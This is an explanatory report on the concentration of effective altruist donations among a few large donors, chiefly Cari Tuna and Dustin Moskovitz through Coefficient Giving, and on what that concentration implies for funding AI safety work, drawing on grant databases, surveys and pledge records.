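# Why a few wealthy donors provide most effective altruist giving, and what that means for funding AI safety

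## What is effective altruist giving, and who counts as a committed donor?

Effective altruism is a movement and field of research whose members try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good, then act on what they find. Staff of Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes giving, and 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers, coined the name in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply the ideas, by the movement's own estimate in *Effective altruism in depth*. They start from the view that charitable projects differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life, while insecticide-treated bednets in poor countries save a child's life for about $5,500.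 Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which has led them to work on malaria and extreme poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI.

Effective altruist giving means donations that people choose by comparing how much good each dollar does, where the donor either identifies with effective altruism or follows its advisers. More than 150,000 donors have given over $2 billion to charities that GiveWell, a research organisation, recommends for their cost-effectiveness. Those gifts count, even though many of the donors have presumably never called themselves effective altruists. The definition excludes a gift that an effective altruist makes to her old college without first comparing it with the alternatives.

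Moore (2026), who works at Giving What We Can, counts more than 70 organisations in effective giving that evaluate charities, raise money for them or do both. Only nine of the evaluators have the equivalent of three or more full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking.

### How the money moves

In a direct gift, the donor pays the charity, which can spend the money at once. The donor must choose the charity or use a list of recommendations from an adviser such as GiveWell.

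A pooled fund takes money from many donors, and its managers choose the recipients. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and young organisations, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for charitable projects. The Astralis Foundation, a pool for richer donors, combines money from well over a dozen of them and funds AI safety mainly in Europe and Asia.

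A donor-advised fund is a charitable account. The donor contributes cash or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the organisation that runs the account has legal control of the money, and the donor can only advise on its use. In practice the organisation nearly always follows the advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) adds that the donor cannot take the money back and that the law sets no minimum annual payout from an account, both of which matter for estimates of future giving.

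A private foundation is a charity that usually has one family or company behind it. It costs more to run and has to follow more rules, including a minimum payout of about 5% of assets a year. A foundation that pays out less owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

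A family with billions to give needs more research than it can do itself, and can pay a grantmaker to do it. The main example in effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its staff investigate charities and recommend grants, most of which are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal until 2010, when she left to plan the couple's giving full-time. The foundation dates from May 2011, according to *Good Ventures* (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015). Tuna now chairs both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It stayed separate from the couple's foundation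 so that it could one day advise other donors too (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It now runs pooled funds, including one to fight lead poisoning, to which twelve philanthropic partners have committed more than $125 million.

Jaan Tallinn is the other individual whose name recurs in AI safety funding. According to SCAI's conference profile *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), he was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, and co-founded two organisations that study catastrophic risks, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where part-time recommenders assess applications and the funder decides what to pay. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026, so two of the best-known sources of AI safety money now draw partly on the same fortune.

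The same money can pass through several of these routes. An engineer at an AI company may put shares into a donor-advised fund and recommend a grant from it to a pooled fund, whose managers then pay a charity that makes small grants itself. Adding up what each organisation reports will count that money several times. Manifund warns of this double counting in its own table, where Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, may reappear as BlueDot's grants to individuals.

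### Pledges, jobs and donor tiers

Most adherents have no foundation. They usually commit by taking the 10% Pledge, a public promise that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched with Giving What We Can in 2009. Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* commits signatories to giving at least a tenth of their earnings, for life or until they retire, to the organisations that will help other people most with the money. They choose the charities themselves. People who are unsure can take a Trial Pledge of at least 1% of income for between six months and five years. Signatories of the Further Pledge set themselves a living allowance and give away all income above it; Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* reports 22 of them.

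Arbital's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* lists among the movement's basic questions whether to take a high-paying job and give the money to charity, or to work for a charity. The first option, called earning to give, means donating much of one's pay. A trader on $500,000 who gives away half contributes $250,000 a year. The second, direct work, means working on the problem oneself, for example as a safety researcher. The two are linked because donors have to fund the salaries of researchers at charities. When someone who earns to give leaves finance for a donor-funded institute, the movement loses a source of donations and has another salary to fund.

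Annual gifts range from a few dollars to hundreds of millions, so the table groups donors into five tiers. The right-hand column gives the income at which a person who donates exactly a tenth would fall into each tier.

| Donor tier (gifts per year) | Yearly income at which a tenth falls in the tier |
|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Under $100,000 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| $100,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
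| $1 million to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million |
| Above $10 million | Above $100 million |

Someone who gives half of her income reaches each tier with a fifth of the income shown. The tiers also roughly match how much personal attention a donor can get. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, opens its private funds to people who give over $100,000 and its advisory service to people who give at least $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving invites inquiries from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Smaller donors rely mostly on published recommendations and open funds. Because the tiers are based on a single year's giving, a founder who sells her company and donates $5 million may appear near the top only in that year.

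### Stock and flow

The stock of effective altruist money is the wealth that donors have, at a given time, set aside to give, and the flow is the amount they give each year. If donors give 3% of a $10 billion fortune in a year, the flow is $300 million. Treating the $10 billion as the yearly budget would overstate that budget more than thirtyfold.

How much a donor gives each year depends as much on the payout rate as on the size of the fortune. If the same $10 billion sat in a private foundation, the 5% rule would raise the annual payout to about $500 million. If the money earned 5% a year and the owner paid out 3%, the fortune would grow by $200 million a year. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so they must give faster than their investments grow. They have given over $4 billion so far.

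Charitable money can be pledged, held or paid out. Pledged money still belongs to the donor. Held money is in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, legally bound for charity but unspent. Money counts as paid out only when an organisation that does the work receives it. Even a funder that is actively making grants can have paid out far less than it has announced. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments by late September 2026 and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy article that Manifund cites. Donor-advised funds paid out about 24% of their assets on average in the 2020 financial year, but in a study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, 35% paid out nothing in 2020. The study left out the big national providers, which hold most of the money, so the share of idle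 accounts elsewhere is unknown.

Insiders at a newly listed company face an extra delay because a lock-up bars them from selling or transferring most of their shares for a period after the stock-market listing. Many employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report that KSL carried.

Even when money is free to move, someone has to decide where it goes. Grantmaking capacity is the amount that a funder's staff can investigate and pay out well in a year. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 people work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, and about one at the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller pool that specialises in urgent grants.

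### Committed donors and sympathisers

The committed donor pool consists of the people who have given, or publicly promised to give, a large part of their income or wealth in this way, together with the money they hold for it. Someone who agrees with the arguments and sends a bednet charity $200 each December has made an effective altruist gift, but is a sympathiser, not a committed donor. The movement's newsletter has more than 60,000 subscribers, whereas Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* showed 11,476 lifetime pledgers in mid-November 2026. These counts are only rough guides to the size of each group, since some subscribers are merely curious and some large donors never sign a pledge.

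"A large part" has no exact threshold. For people who live on a salary, the usual minimum is a tenth of income. For a billionaire whose wealth is in stock, income can be a poor measure, and the fraction of the fortune given away is a better one.

A pledge does not guarantee a donation. The 10% Pledge is not a contract, and Giving What We Can lets anyone who can no longer keep it resign through a form. The charity also doesn't know how many people keep it. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) says that staff can see the donations of only about 30% of pledgers. It reports weak evidence that a large proportion of the others are not meeting the pledge, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many give without recording it. By 2022 members had pledged more than $2.5 billion, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*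 (2022), while recorded donations under lifetime and trial pledges came to $396 million by mid-November 2026. Much of the difference must be a tenth of salaries that members have yet to earn, but nobody can say how much of it will never be donated.

A donor who has already put money into a foundation or a donor-advised fund cannot take it back for personal use, but the timing and recipients of the grants may still be undecided. The law requires the money to go to charity but not to a particular cause, so a foundation's founders could switch from funding malaria work to funding opera. Money already set aside is therefore a firmer commitment than a promise to give, though a promise can be large enough to matter anyway. For example, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

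### What counts as AI safety work

AI safety work is technical research, policy work and training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The technical research includes alignment, which is the study of how to keep AI systems serving human values even when they are as capable as people or more so, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Policy staff work on laws, standards and international agreements. Training programmes bring new people into technical research and policy.

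Donors pay for only part of AI safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams, and companies also support outside research. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to safety and security research in Britain. Governments also provide funding, and two US agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, run a joint programme, AI Forge, that offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work.

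Coefficient Giving argues that donors are needed because competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. The rewards of a more capable model come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall largely on others. This argument is about how much companies spend, so it would hold even if their safety teams were excellent. A more practical reason to separate company spending from donations when studying donors is that a company's safety team is funded from the company's revenue, so it neither draws on committed donors' money nor loses funding when a philanthropist changes course.

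Some AI safety funding is hard to classify. The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pools over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, and no one has published how much each gave. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity whose wealth depends on an AI company. Not every AI safety donor is an effective altruist. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025 as part of a broad programme of academic science.

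### Timeline

- 2007: Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld found GiveWell.
- 2009: Toby Ord and William MacAskill launch Giving What We Can in Oxford.
- 2011: Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz create Good Ventures.
- 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market.

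## How much of the money comes from the largest donors?

About half of all effective altruist giving in 2025 went through Coefficient Giving, and roughly 40% came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. These figures are approximate because nobody keeps a register of effective altruist donations. The total has to be estimated from the records of grantmakers and fundraisers, and it depends a good deal on whose records are included.

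### Yearly totals

For *Historical EA funding data*, Rubens (2025) started with the published grant databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, a set of pooled funds. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, supplied summary figures. To avoid counting money twice, Rubens removed any Open Philanthropy grant that also appeared in GiveWell's database, and did the same for EA Funds. All amounts are in 2025 dollars.

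The first version seemed to show a steady decline since 2022. One reader calculated from the data that grants for global health fell 9% between 2022 and 2024, and grants for animal welfare fell 23%. The drop in 2025 looked steeper, but that year's total was partly an estimate. GiveWell's records seemed complete only to the end of June, so Rubens doubled the figure for the first half. Readers then pointed out that GiveWell itself expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the spreadsheet showed. Open Philanthropy's database also seemed to be missing up to half of its 2025 grants for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI and pandemics. Rubens corrected both figures, added Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs, and withdrew the claim of an overall decline.

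Published grant lists lag behind actual grants, and when the largest funder's list has the biggest gaps, estimates based on these lists understate its share. Rubens now refers readers to the *EA Grants Database*, a website that is easier to update but draws on the same published records.

Giving What We Can gets closer to a full count by surveying the organisations. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimates the total at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates about $2 billion for 2025. Both memos count donations that reach an organisation's account and are meant for a charity recommended or funded by an impact-focused evaluator. Only about $180 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved in 2025 meets that definition. An older estimate,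 by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, relies on Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019.

| Period | Total per year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | GiveWell's other donors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2019 (80,000 Hours) | $420 million | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 (Moore and Hoeijmakers) | $1.2 billion | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| 2025 (Moore) | $2 billion | 50% | 25% | 25% |

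The percentages for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the rounded dollar amounts in the memos. Coefficient's share has fallen even though its giving has roughly quadrupled, from about $250 million to $1 billion a year. Some of the fall may only reflect wider coverage, since Giving What We Can surveys dozens of organisations, whereas Todd was estimating largely from memory.

Coefficient's own accounts match Moore's figure. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore supplied about $800 million, the basis for the 40% figure. A charity can use Coefficient's share to see how much money one group of staff allocates, and the couple's share to see how much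 depends on one fortune. The gap between the two shares will widen if more donors give through Coefficient. By comparison, Moore estimates that about 86,000 people gave through all the surveyed organisations in 2025, though some may be counted more than once.

Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That would equal Moore's total for all organisations combined in the previous year. Smith puts Coefficient's giving since 2011 at $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna, updates the figure for the couple's giving through Good Ventures from over $4 billion to more than $5 billion.

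### How much recipients depend on one funder

A single charity can rely on its main funder far more or far less than the movement as a whole does. *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (Rowe, 2023) compares two organisations. Utility Farm, a wild-animal welfare group that Rowe founded in 2016, had about 50 supporters, none of whom dominated its funding. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where Rowe later worked, had around 100 times the revenue, but perhaps two to four times as many small donors and about the same number of people giving more than $1,000.

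Rowe thinks this pattern is common. Organisations often have many donors who give $25 to $100 each, and one to three giant donors who together provide over 95% of the budget. Few people give amounts in between. This is Rowe's impression from years of working in the movement, and he had not surveyed anyone, so the 95% is best read as typical of the most dependent organisations.

Budgets from around 2020 show that Open Philanthropy alone seldom provided that much. It supplied about two-thirds of the Centre for Effective Altruism's income, 48% of Rethink Priorities' and about a third of Animal Charity Evaluators'. It had also given £2.5 million of the first £5.5 million that Oxford's Global Priorities Institute received. These shares are consistent with Rowe's account, since a charity that gets half its money from Open Philanthropy may get nearly all the rest from one or two other large donors.

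Comparing a grant with an organisation's budget can overstate the donor's share of its income. Open Philanthropy provided about 66% of 80,000 Hours' income, although its grant of $2.9 million was 95% of the organisation's expected 2020 budget of $3.1 million. The shares differ because 80,000 Hours was also building up reserves, so its income exceeded its spending.

Recipients as a group can diversify only so far. If one funder supplies half of all the dollars, its average share of recipients' budgets, weighted by size, must also be half. Suppose ten charities spend $100,000 each and an eleventh spends $9 million, and one funder provides half of the combined $10 million. If the ten small charities took nothing from that funder, it would have to supply $5 million of the large charity's $9 million, or 56%. Only money from outside the pool lets one charity reduce its dependence without increasing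 another's. GiveWell's recommended charities can raise such money from the general public much more easily than an institute that studies AI risk.

### Why estimates differ

The largest disagreement is over whether to count GiveWell's donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $691 million, and a group of smaller funders and individual donors closely tied to effective altruism gave about $87 million, which puts Open Philanthropy's share at 89%. Adding GiveWell's $318 million lowers that share to 63%, or somewhat more if part of GiveWell's money came from Open Philanthropy.

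People who leave GiveWell's donors out of the total argue that many of them have no connection with the movement and would not fund its other causes. A count that defines effective altruist giving by its method includes them. Including them raises the total but not the amount available for AI safety, because GiveWell directs all its money to global health.

If funders count as effective altruist because of their method, it is hard to decide which ones to exclude. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* thought it plausible that most effective altruist funding comes from grantmakers that nobody counts, because many kinds of foundations support the same charities. The Gates Foundation is the biggest example. When asked why it was missing, Moore replied that he did not know how much of its grantmaking would qualify. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was about a tenth of the size of the Gates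 Foundation in 2025, so counting all of the Gates Foundation's grants would raise the total from $2 billion to around $12 billion and cut Coefficient's share from a half to a twelfth. Nobody proposes counting all of them, but even a small part would change the percentages.

Regranted money can be counted twice. GiveWell raised $415 million in 2024, but Moore and Hoeijmakers credit it with about $240 million. Most of the difference is probably Open Philanthropy's money, which they had already counted. Moore confirms that the $490 million figure for GiveWell in 2025 excludes Coefficient's grants.

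Anyone who finds a duplicate grant has to decide which funder to remove it from. Rubens removed duplicates from Open Philanthropy's side, which makes Open Philanthropy look smaller. An earlier compiler had removed them from GiveWell's side, and so deleted whole grants that other donors had also helped fund.

Whether grants involving both organisations are counted under Coefficient or GiveWell could move the 2026 figures by several percentage points. Coefficient set aside $175 million that year for charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell's total grantmaking may reach $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). If Coefficient gives $2 billion and both totals include the $175 million, the two organisations together will have moved $2.825 billion. Coefficient's share is 71% if the $175 million is counted under Coefficient and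 65% if it is counted under GiveWell. A count meant to identify the donors should credit the money to Coefficient. Anyone compiling later figures will face the same choice over the $1 billion commitment in the title, which Coefficient made in July 2026.

Annual totals also depend on timing. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy has sometimes recorded all of a three- or five-year grant in the first year, which made its 2017 giving look unusually high. By Moore's count, GiveWell took in about $490 million from other donors in 2025 but committed $418 million in grants, since donations received in one year can be granted in the next.

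Private gifts are the hardest to find because they are public only if the donor or the charity publishes them. A tally published in June 2023 put funding for community building, which includes local groups, conferences and career advice, at $245 million since 2012. About two-thirds of it came from Open Philanthropy. Luke Ding, a private donor who had supported the movement from its early days, checked his records and found that his gifts alone were more than three times the tally's entire "other donors" category. He thought that the category might be too small by a factor of more than 15 once other people's private gifts were counted as well.

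The compiler then collected figures from private donors, including at least half of the major ones, and added more organisations to the tally. The total rose to about $290 million, of which Open Philanthropy's main community-building team provided about 55%. Ding's correction was therefore very large for its category but moderate relative to the total, because most of the missing gifts dated from 2012 to 2016, when the movement was small. The compiler guessed that the true total was between $300 million and $400 million, which would put the team's share between 40% and 53%.

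### Differences between causes

Some people in the movement object that it is an exaggeration to call work outside community building 90% dependent on Open Philanthropy. They point to donors who support the same work without joining effective altruism. The Navigation Fund, for example, pays for work on shrimp welfare. Crustacean Compassion, a charity for crabs and lobsters, had existed for five years before Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2021. In Germany and Switzerland, nearly 10,000 people gave €19 million through the fundraising organisation Effektiv Spenden in 2023.

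They also cite the donations that pass through Giving What We Can's platform. In a year around 2024, by an unofficial count, these came to about $34 million:

| Cause | Donations through Giving What We Can's platform |
|---|---|
| Climate change | $13 million |
| Global health and wellbeing | $10 million |
| Animal welfare | $5 million |
| Global catastrophic risks | $4 million |
| Effective giving and effective altruism | $2 million |

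The platform's users spread their money across causes, but $34 million is only about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy was giving each year. One donor's $10 million gift made up most of the climate figure. The count excludes donations that members made elsewhere and reported later.

Moore's 2025 figures allow a better test because he estimates how the money is split among causes, both for Coefficient and for all the other organisations. The amounts below are his rounded percentages multiplied by the totals.

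| Cause, 2025 | Through Coefficient Giving | Through all other organisations | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | $500 million | $100 million | over 80% |
| Animal welfare | $100 million | $50 million | about two-thirds |
| Global health | $350 million | $690 million | about a third |
| Climate change | little or none | $100 million | near zero |

On these numbers, the objection is right about global health and climate change, where most of the money comes from donors other than the largest, but wrong about global catastrophic risks, which include AI safety. The movement-wide share of 50% averages across very different causes, so it understates how much AI safety organisations depend on the largest donors and overstates how much malaria charities do.

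The amounts are only as accurate as the percentages, which Moore calls a rough look, and his survey leaves out some funders. One is Macroscopic Ventures, whose staff expected to give close to $40 million in 2025. Even if all of that counted as funding for catastrophic risks, Coefficient's share would still be nearly 80%.

Funding for community building was more concentrated in 2024 than funding for any of these causes. The percentages that Moore and Hoeijmakers published imply that Open Philanthropy gave about $130 million to charities that support the movement or other charities, and that all organisations, including Open Philanthropy, gave about $120 million. Rounding must account for the mismatch, but Open Philanthropy evidently provided nearly all of the money.

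### The stock of money behind the grants

The largest donors have accounted for a greater share of the money committed to effective altruism than of the money given each year. In July 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX accounted for $39 billion of this, or 85%. Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of yearly giving at the time. The FTX founders were giving only millions of dollars a year. They had not yet set up a foundation, and much of their wealth was in company shares they could not easily sell.

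Todd warned that his figures were extremely rough and that he had not checked them with the donors. He left out Bill Gates and several billionaires who seemed sympathetic, and for most donors he did not account for the chance that they would lose interest. His total includes money already held, such as Good Ventures' fortune, as well as pledges from Giving What We Can's members and over $3 billion in pledges from the entrepreneurs of Founders Pledge. Donors were giving away about 1% of the total each year. He noted that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80% in a crash.

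The stock of effective altruist money peaked in 2022 at close to $50 billion. In mid-2022, Forbes estimated that Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's main founder, had $24 billion, and Moskovitz's fortune made up most of the rest of the stock. When FTX collapsed that November, about half of the stock disappeared.

Moskovitz's part of the stock is also uncertain. In November 2022 he said that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was about right, except that it missed about $3 billion already in foundations, while Forbes's estimate was around half of Bloomberg's. An estimate of the stock based on public rankings could therefore have been wrong by a factor of two about the largest donor, depending on the ranking used.

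Todd's figures imply that Tuna and Moskovitz had about $21 billion in 2021. They gave away roughly $2.5 billion between 2022 and 2025, and the value of their shares has changed, so the 2021 figure is a poor guide to their current wealth. The $800 million they gave in 2025 would be just under 4% of their fortune if they still had $21 billion, and nearly 8% if they had half as much. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple were approaching a spend-down rate, meaning a rate of giving that would eventually use up their fortune.

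Todd expected that Tuna and Moskovitz would have to give about $1 billion a year to give away all their money in their lifetimes, and they are now close to that. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged more than twice the total committed to effective altruism at its 2022 peak, but Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money that charities receive through Coefficient.

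## How many people give at very high levels?

Probably between 5 and 25 donors give more than $10 million a year to effective altruist causes, counting a couple as one donor, and perhaps 40 to 200 more give between $1 million and $10 million. The ranges are wide because very few of these people are publicly known. Estimating the rest means combining surveys of the movement's members, Giving What We Can's pledge records, and what funds and advisers disclose about their donors. Surveys are a fair guide to gifts of up to about $100,000 a year, and pledge records are a fair guide up to about $1 million, but most of the evidence on larger gifts is indirect.

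### Survey answers

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* is the latest edition of the survey to include donation amounts. The team then stopped asking about them to save space and because income and donations are sensitive subjects. Of the 2,056 respondents, 1,423 reported what they had given in 2019, including about 280 who had given nothing. The results are similar to those of the two previous surveys.

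| Year of giving | People reporting | Median | Mean | Top 10% starts at | Top 1% starts at | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,891 | about $750 | $9,761 | $10,000 | $75,000 | about $18 million |
| 2018 | about 1,700 | $684 | $9,370 | $11,000 | $110,000 | $16.1 million |
| 2019 | 1,423 | $528 | $7,516 | $9,972 | $89,560 | $10.7 million |

The mean for 2019 is 14 times the median because a few people gave so much. About 1.3% of donors provided 60% of the money. Gifts over $500,000 made up 36% of the total, or roughly $3.9 million, so at most seven people made them. With so few large donors, the totals can change a lot when one or two skip a survey. British respondents were 11% of the 2019 sample but gave 41% of the money, and their lead disappears when the analysts cap each gift at $100,000.

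The median respondent gave about 3% of their income, and only one in five gave a tenth or more. Some respondents were students or had only just joined, but full-time workers who earned over $10,000 and were not studying also gave a median of about 3%. The minority of respondents who said where their money went reported giving $1.7 million to global poverty and about $418,000 to charities working on AI and the long-term future.

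A much higher total is sometimes quoted for 2017. The forum post *What is the size of the EA community?* (EdoArad, 2019) gives about $35 million, apparently by multiplying the mean donation of $9,761 by the 3,500 people said to have taken the survey. But only 1,891 people reported their donations to Rethink Priorities, so the total was about $18 million. The published breakdown confirms the lower figure, since gifts between $1,000 and $10,000 came to $2.57 million and made up 14% of the money.

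The 2018 figures are the easiest to scale up because their size bands match the donor tiers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 9.4% of respondents (about 160 people) gave between $10,000 and $100,000 in 2018, with an average of $28,000. Another 1.3% (about 22 people) gave more than $100,000, with an average of $415,000.

To estimate how many members the survey had reached, a separate analysis in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* compared the respondents with groups of roughly known size:

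- In a poll of staff at three effective altruist organisations, 11 of 28 said they had taken the survey.
- The movement's online forum had about 1,522 active accounts, and 613 respondents called themselves members.
- Organisers of local groups estimated that 2,124 people attended regularly, and 907 respondents belonged to a group.

All three comparisons give a figure close to 40% for highly engaged members. The analysis estimated that there were about 2,300 of these members. It estimated the number of active members at about 6,500, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000, assuming that the survey had reached a smaller share of less engaged members. Only 19% of Giving What We Can's members had taken the previous year's survey.

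If the survey reached 40% of donors, about 400 people gave between $10,000 and $100,000 in 2018, and about 55 gave more. These are low estimates because nearly a third of respondents skipped the donation question. If the survey reached only 20% of donors, and the people who skipped the question gave as much as those who answered, the estimates rise to about 1,200 and 160.

Rethink Priorities made a similar calculation for the total given in 2019. It assumed that people who skipped the question gave half as much as those who answered, and that 30% of members had taken part. These assumptions raise the $10.7 million to $43.6 million. A second estimate, which allowed for uncertainty in each step, came to $78 million, with a 95% range of $41 million to $140 million. Benjamin Todd's estimate from about the same time implies $84 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy and GiveWell's supporters,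 which is close to the second figure.

The analysts left billionaires out of both calculations because they thought them extremely unlikely to respond. Highly paid people tend to have less time for surveys, and some senior figures in the movement worried that their answers would identify them. A survey can also miss a group this small by chance. If three people gave over $10 million, and each had the same roughly 27% chance as anyone else of taking the survey and answering the donation question, the survey would miss all three almost 40% of the time. Million-dollar donors do occasionally respond, and the largest gift for 2016 in the *EA Survey 2017 Series* was about $1.93 million.

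### Pledge records

Giving What We Can has 11,476 lifetime pledgers, more than five times the number of people who took the 2020 survey. According to Giving What We Can, almost 900 people took the 10% Pledge in 2024, up from 600 in 2023. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) breaks down the gifts that pledgers recorded for 2023.

| Gifts recorded for 2023 | Pledgers | Total |
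|---|---|---|
| Over $25,000 | 182 | $10.95 million |
| $5,000 to $25,000 | 929 | $9.68 million |
| $5,000 or less | 1,726 | $2.97 million |
| None | 5,274 | $0 |

The breakdown leaves out pledgers who average more than $1 million a year. Whitfield reports separately that the ten largest pledge donors of 2023 gave between about $445,000 and $7 million each, for a total of at least $11 million. Even if all ten are missing from the breakdown, they supplied at least 30% of the money that pledgers recorded that year.

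Giving What We Can's most recent evaluation, the *2025 Impact evaluation*, has less detail about the largest donors. It reports that donors who give $10,000 to $100,000 contribute more in total than any other bracket, and that several pledgers now give $1 million or more. The two evaluations are compatible, since a bracket can give more than any other without giving most of the money. The ranking also depends on whether the total includes the largest donors, whom Whitfield left out of most calculations.

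In Whitfield's figures for 2023, 1,111 pledgers gave over $5,000 and 182 gave over $25,000, so the number of donors fell by slightly more than half each time the amount doubled. If the same rate holds for other amounts, about 510 pledgers gave over $10,000, 38 gave over $100,000 and three gave over $1 million, in addition to the few very large donors missing from the table. The ten largest donors provide a partial check. The same rate implies that seven people gave $445,000 or more, not counting anyone Whitfield excluded, so the assumption is at least roughly right in that range.

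Only about 30% of pledgers still record gifts five years after they sign, although those who continue give about as much as before. The 2025 evaluation found that pledgers drop out faster than earlier estimates suggested, and that the ones who stay give more over time. Its estimate for the average new pledger is roughly $100,000 in lifetime donations, after allowing for dropouts.

People with no recorded donations may still be giving, and the records seem to be most complete for large donors. Whitfield asked a sample of pledgers to check their records for 2023. Of those with more than $25,000 on record, 70% replied, compared with 10% of those with nothing on record. Three of the large donors corrected their figures, by only $1,000 in total. Fourteen people with $5,000 or less on record said they had given a total of $182,540, but had recorded only $27,900. Some of them belong in the next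 tier up, so the estimate of 510 pledgers above $10,000 is probably too low. But these samples are tiny, and the donors reported their own giving.

Some large donors use Giving What We Can's platform without taking a pledge. In 2024 one anonymous person gave about $10 million through it, and another gave about $600,000. Whitfield's team identified nine more whose gifts ranged from $140,000 to $530,000. A count of pledgers would therefore miss at least ten people who gave between $100,000 and $1 million through this platform alone.

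### The largest donors

Very few people are publicly known to give over $10 million a year in this way.

| Donor | Evidence of yearly giving |
|---|---|
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | About $800 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025; another $29 million from Moskovitz through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $34 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 |
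| An anonymous donor | About $10 million through Giving What We Can in 2024 |

The 2026 amounts come from Manifund and cover grants the two funders have agreed to pay, some of which may still change. Tallinn has given at this level for several years. The fund he largely finances distributed between $33 million and $41 million a year from 2023 to 2025. He has also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors fund projects together, on condition that others match it. The anonymous donor may be the person whose $10 million gift made up most of the platform's climate donations.

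In 2022, forum commenters discussing effective altruist wealth also named Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple and had supported the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Neither is in the table because the commenters gave no yearly amounts. William MacAskill wrote that year that at least one person earning to give, unconnected with FTX, was worth over $1 billion. He added that several others were on track to give hundreds of millions of dollars in their lifetimes. Someone who gives $300 million over 30 years averages $10 million a year, so a few of these people may already belong in the top tier.

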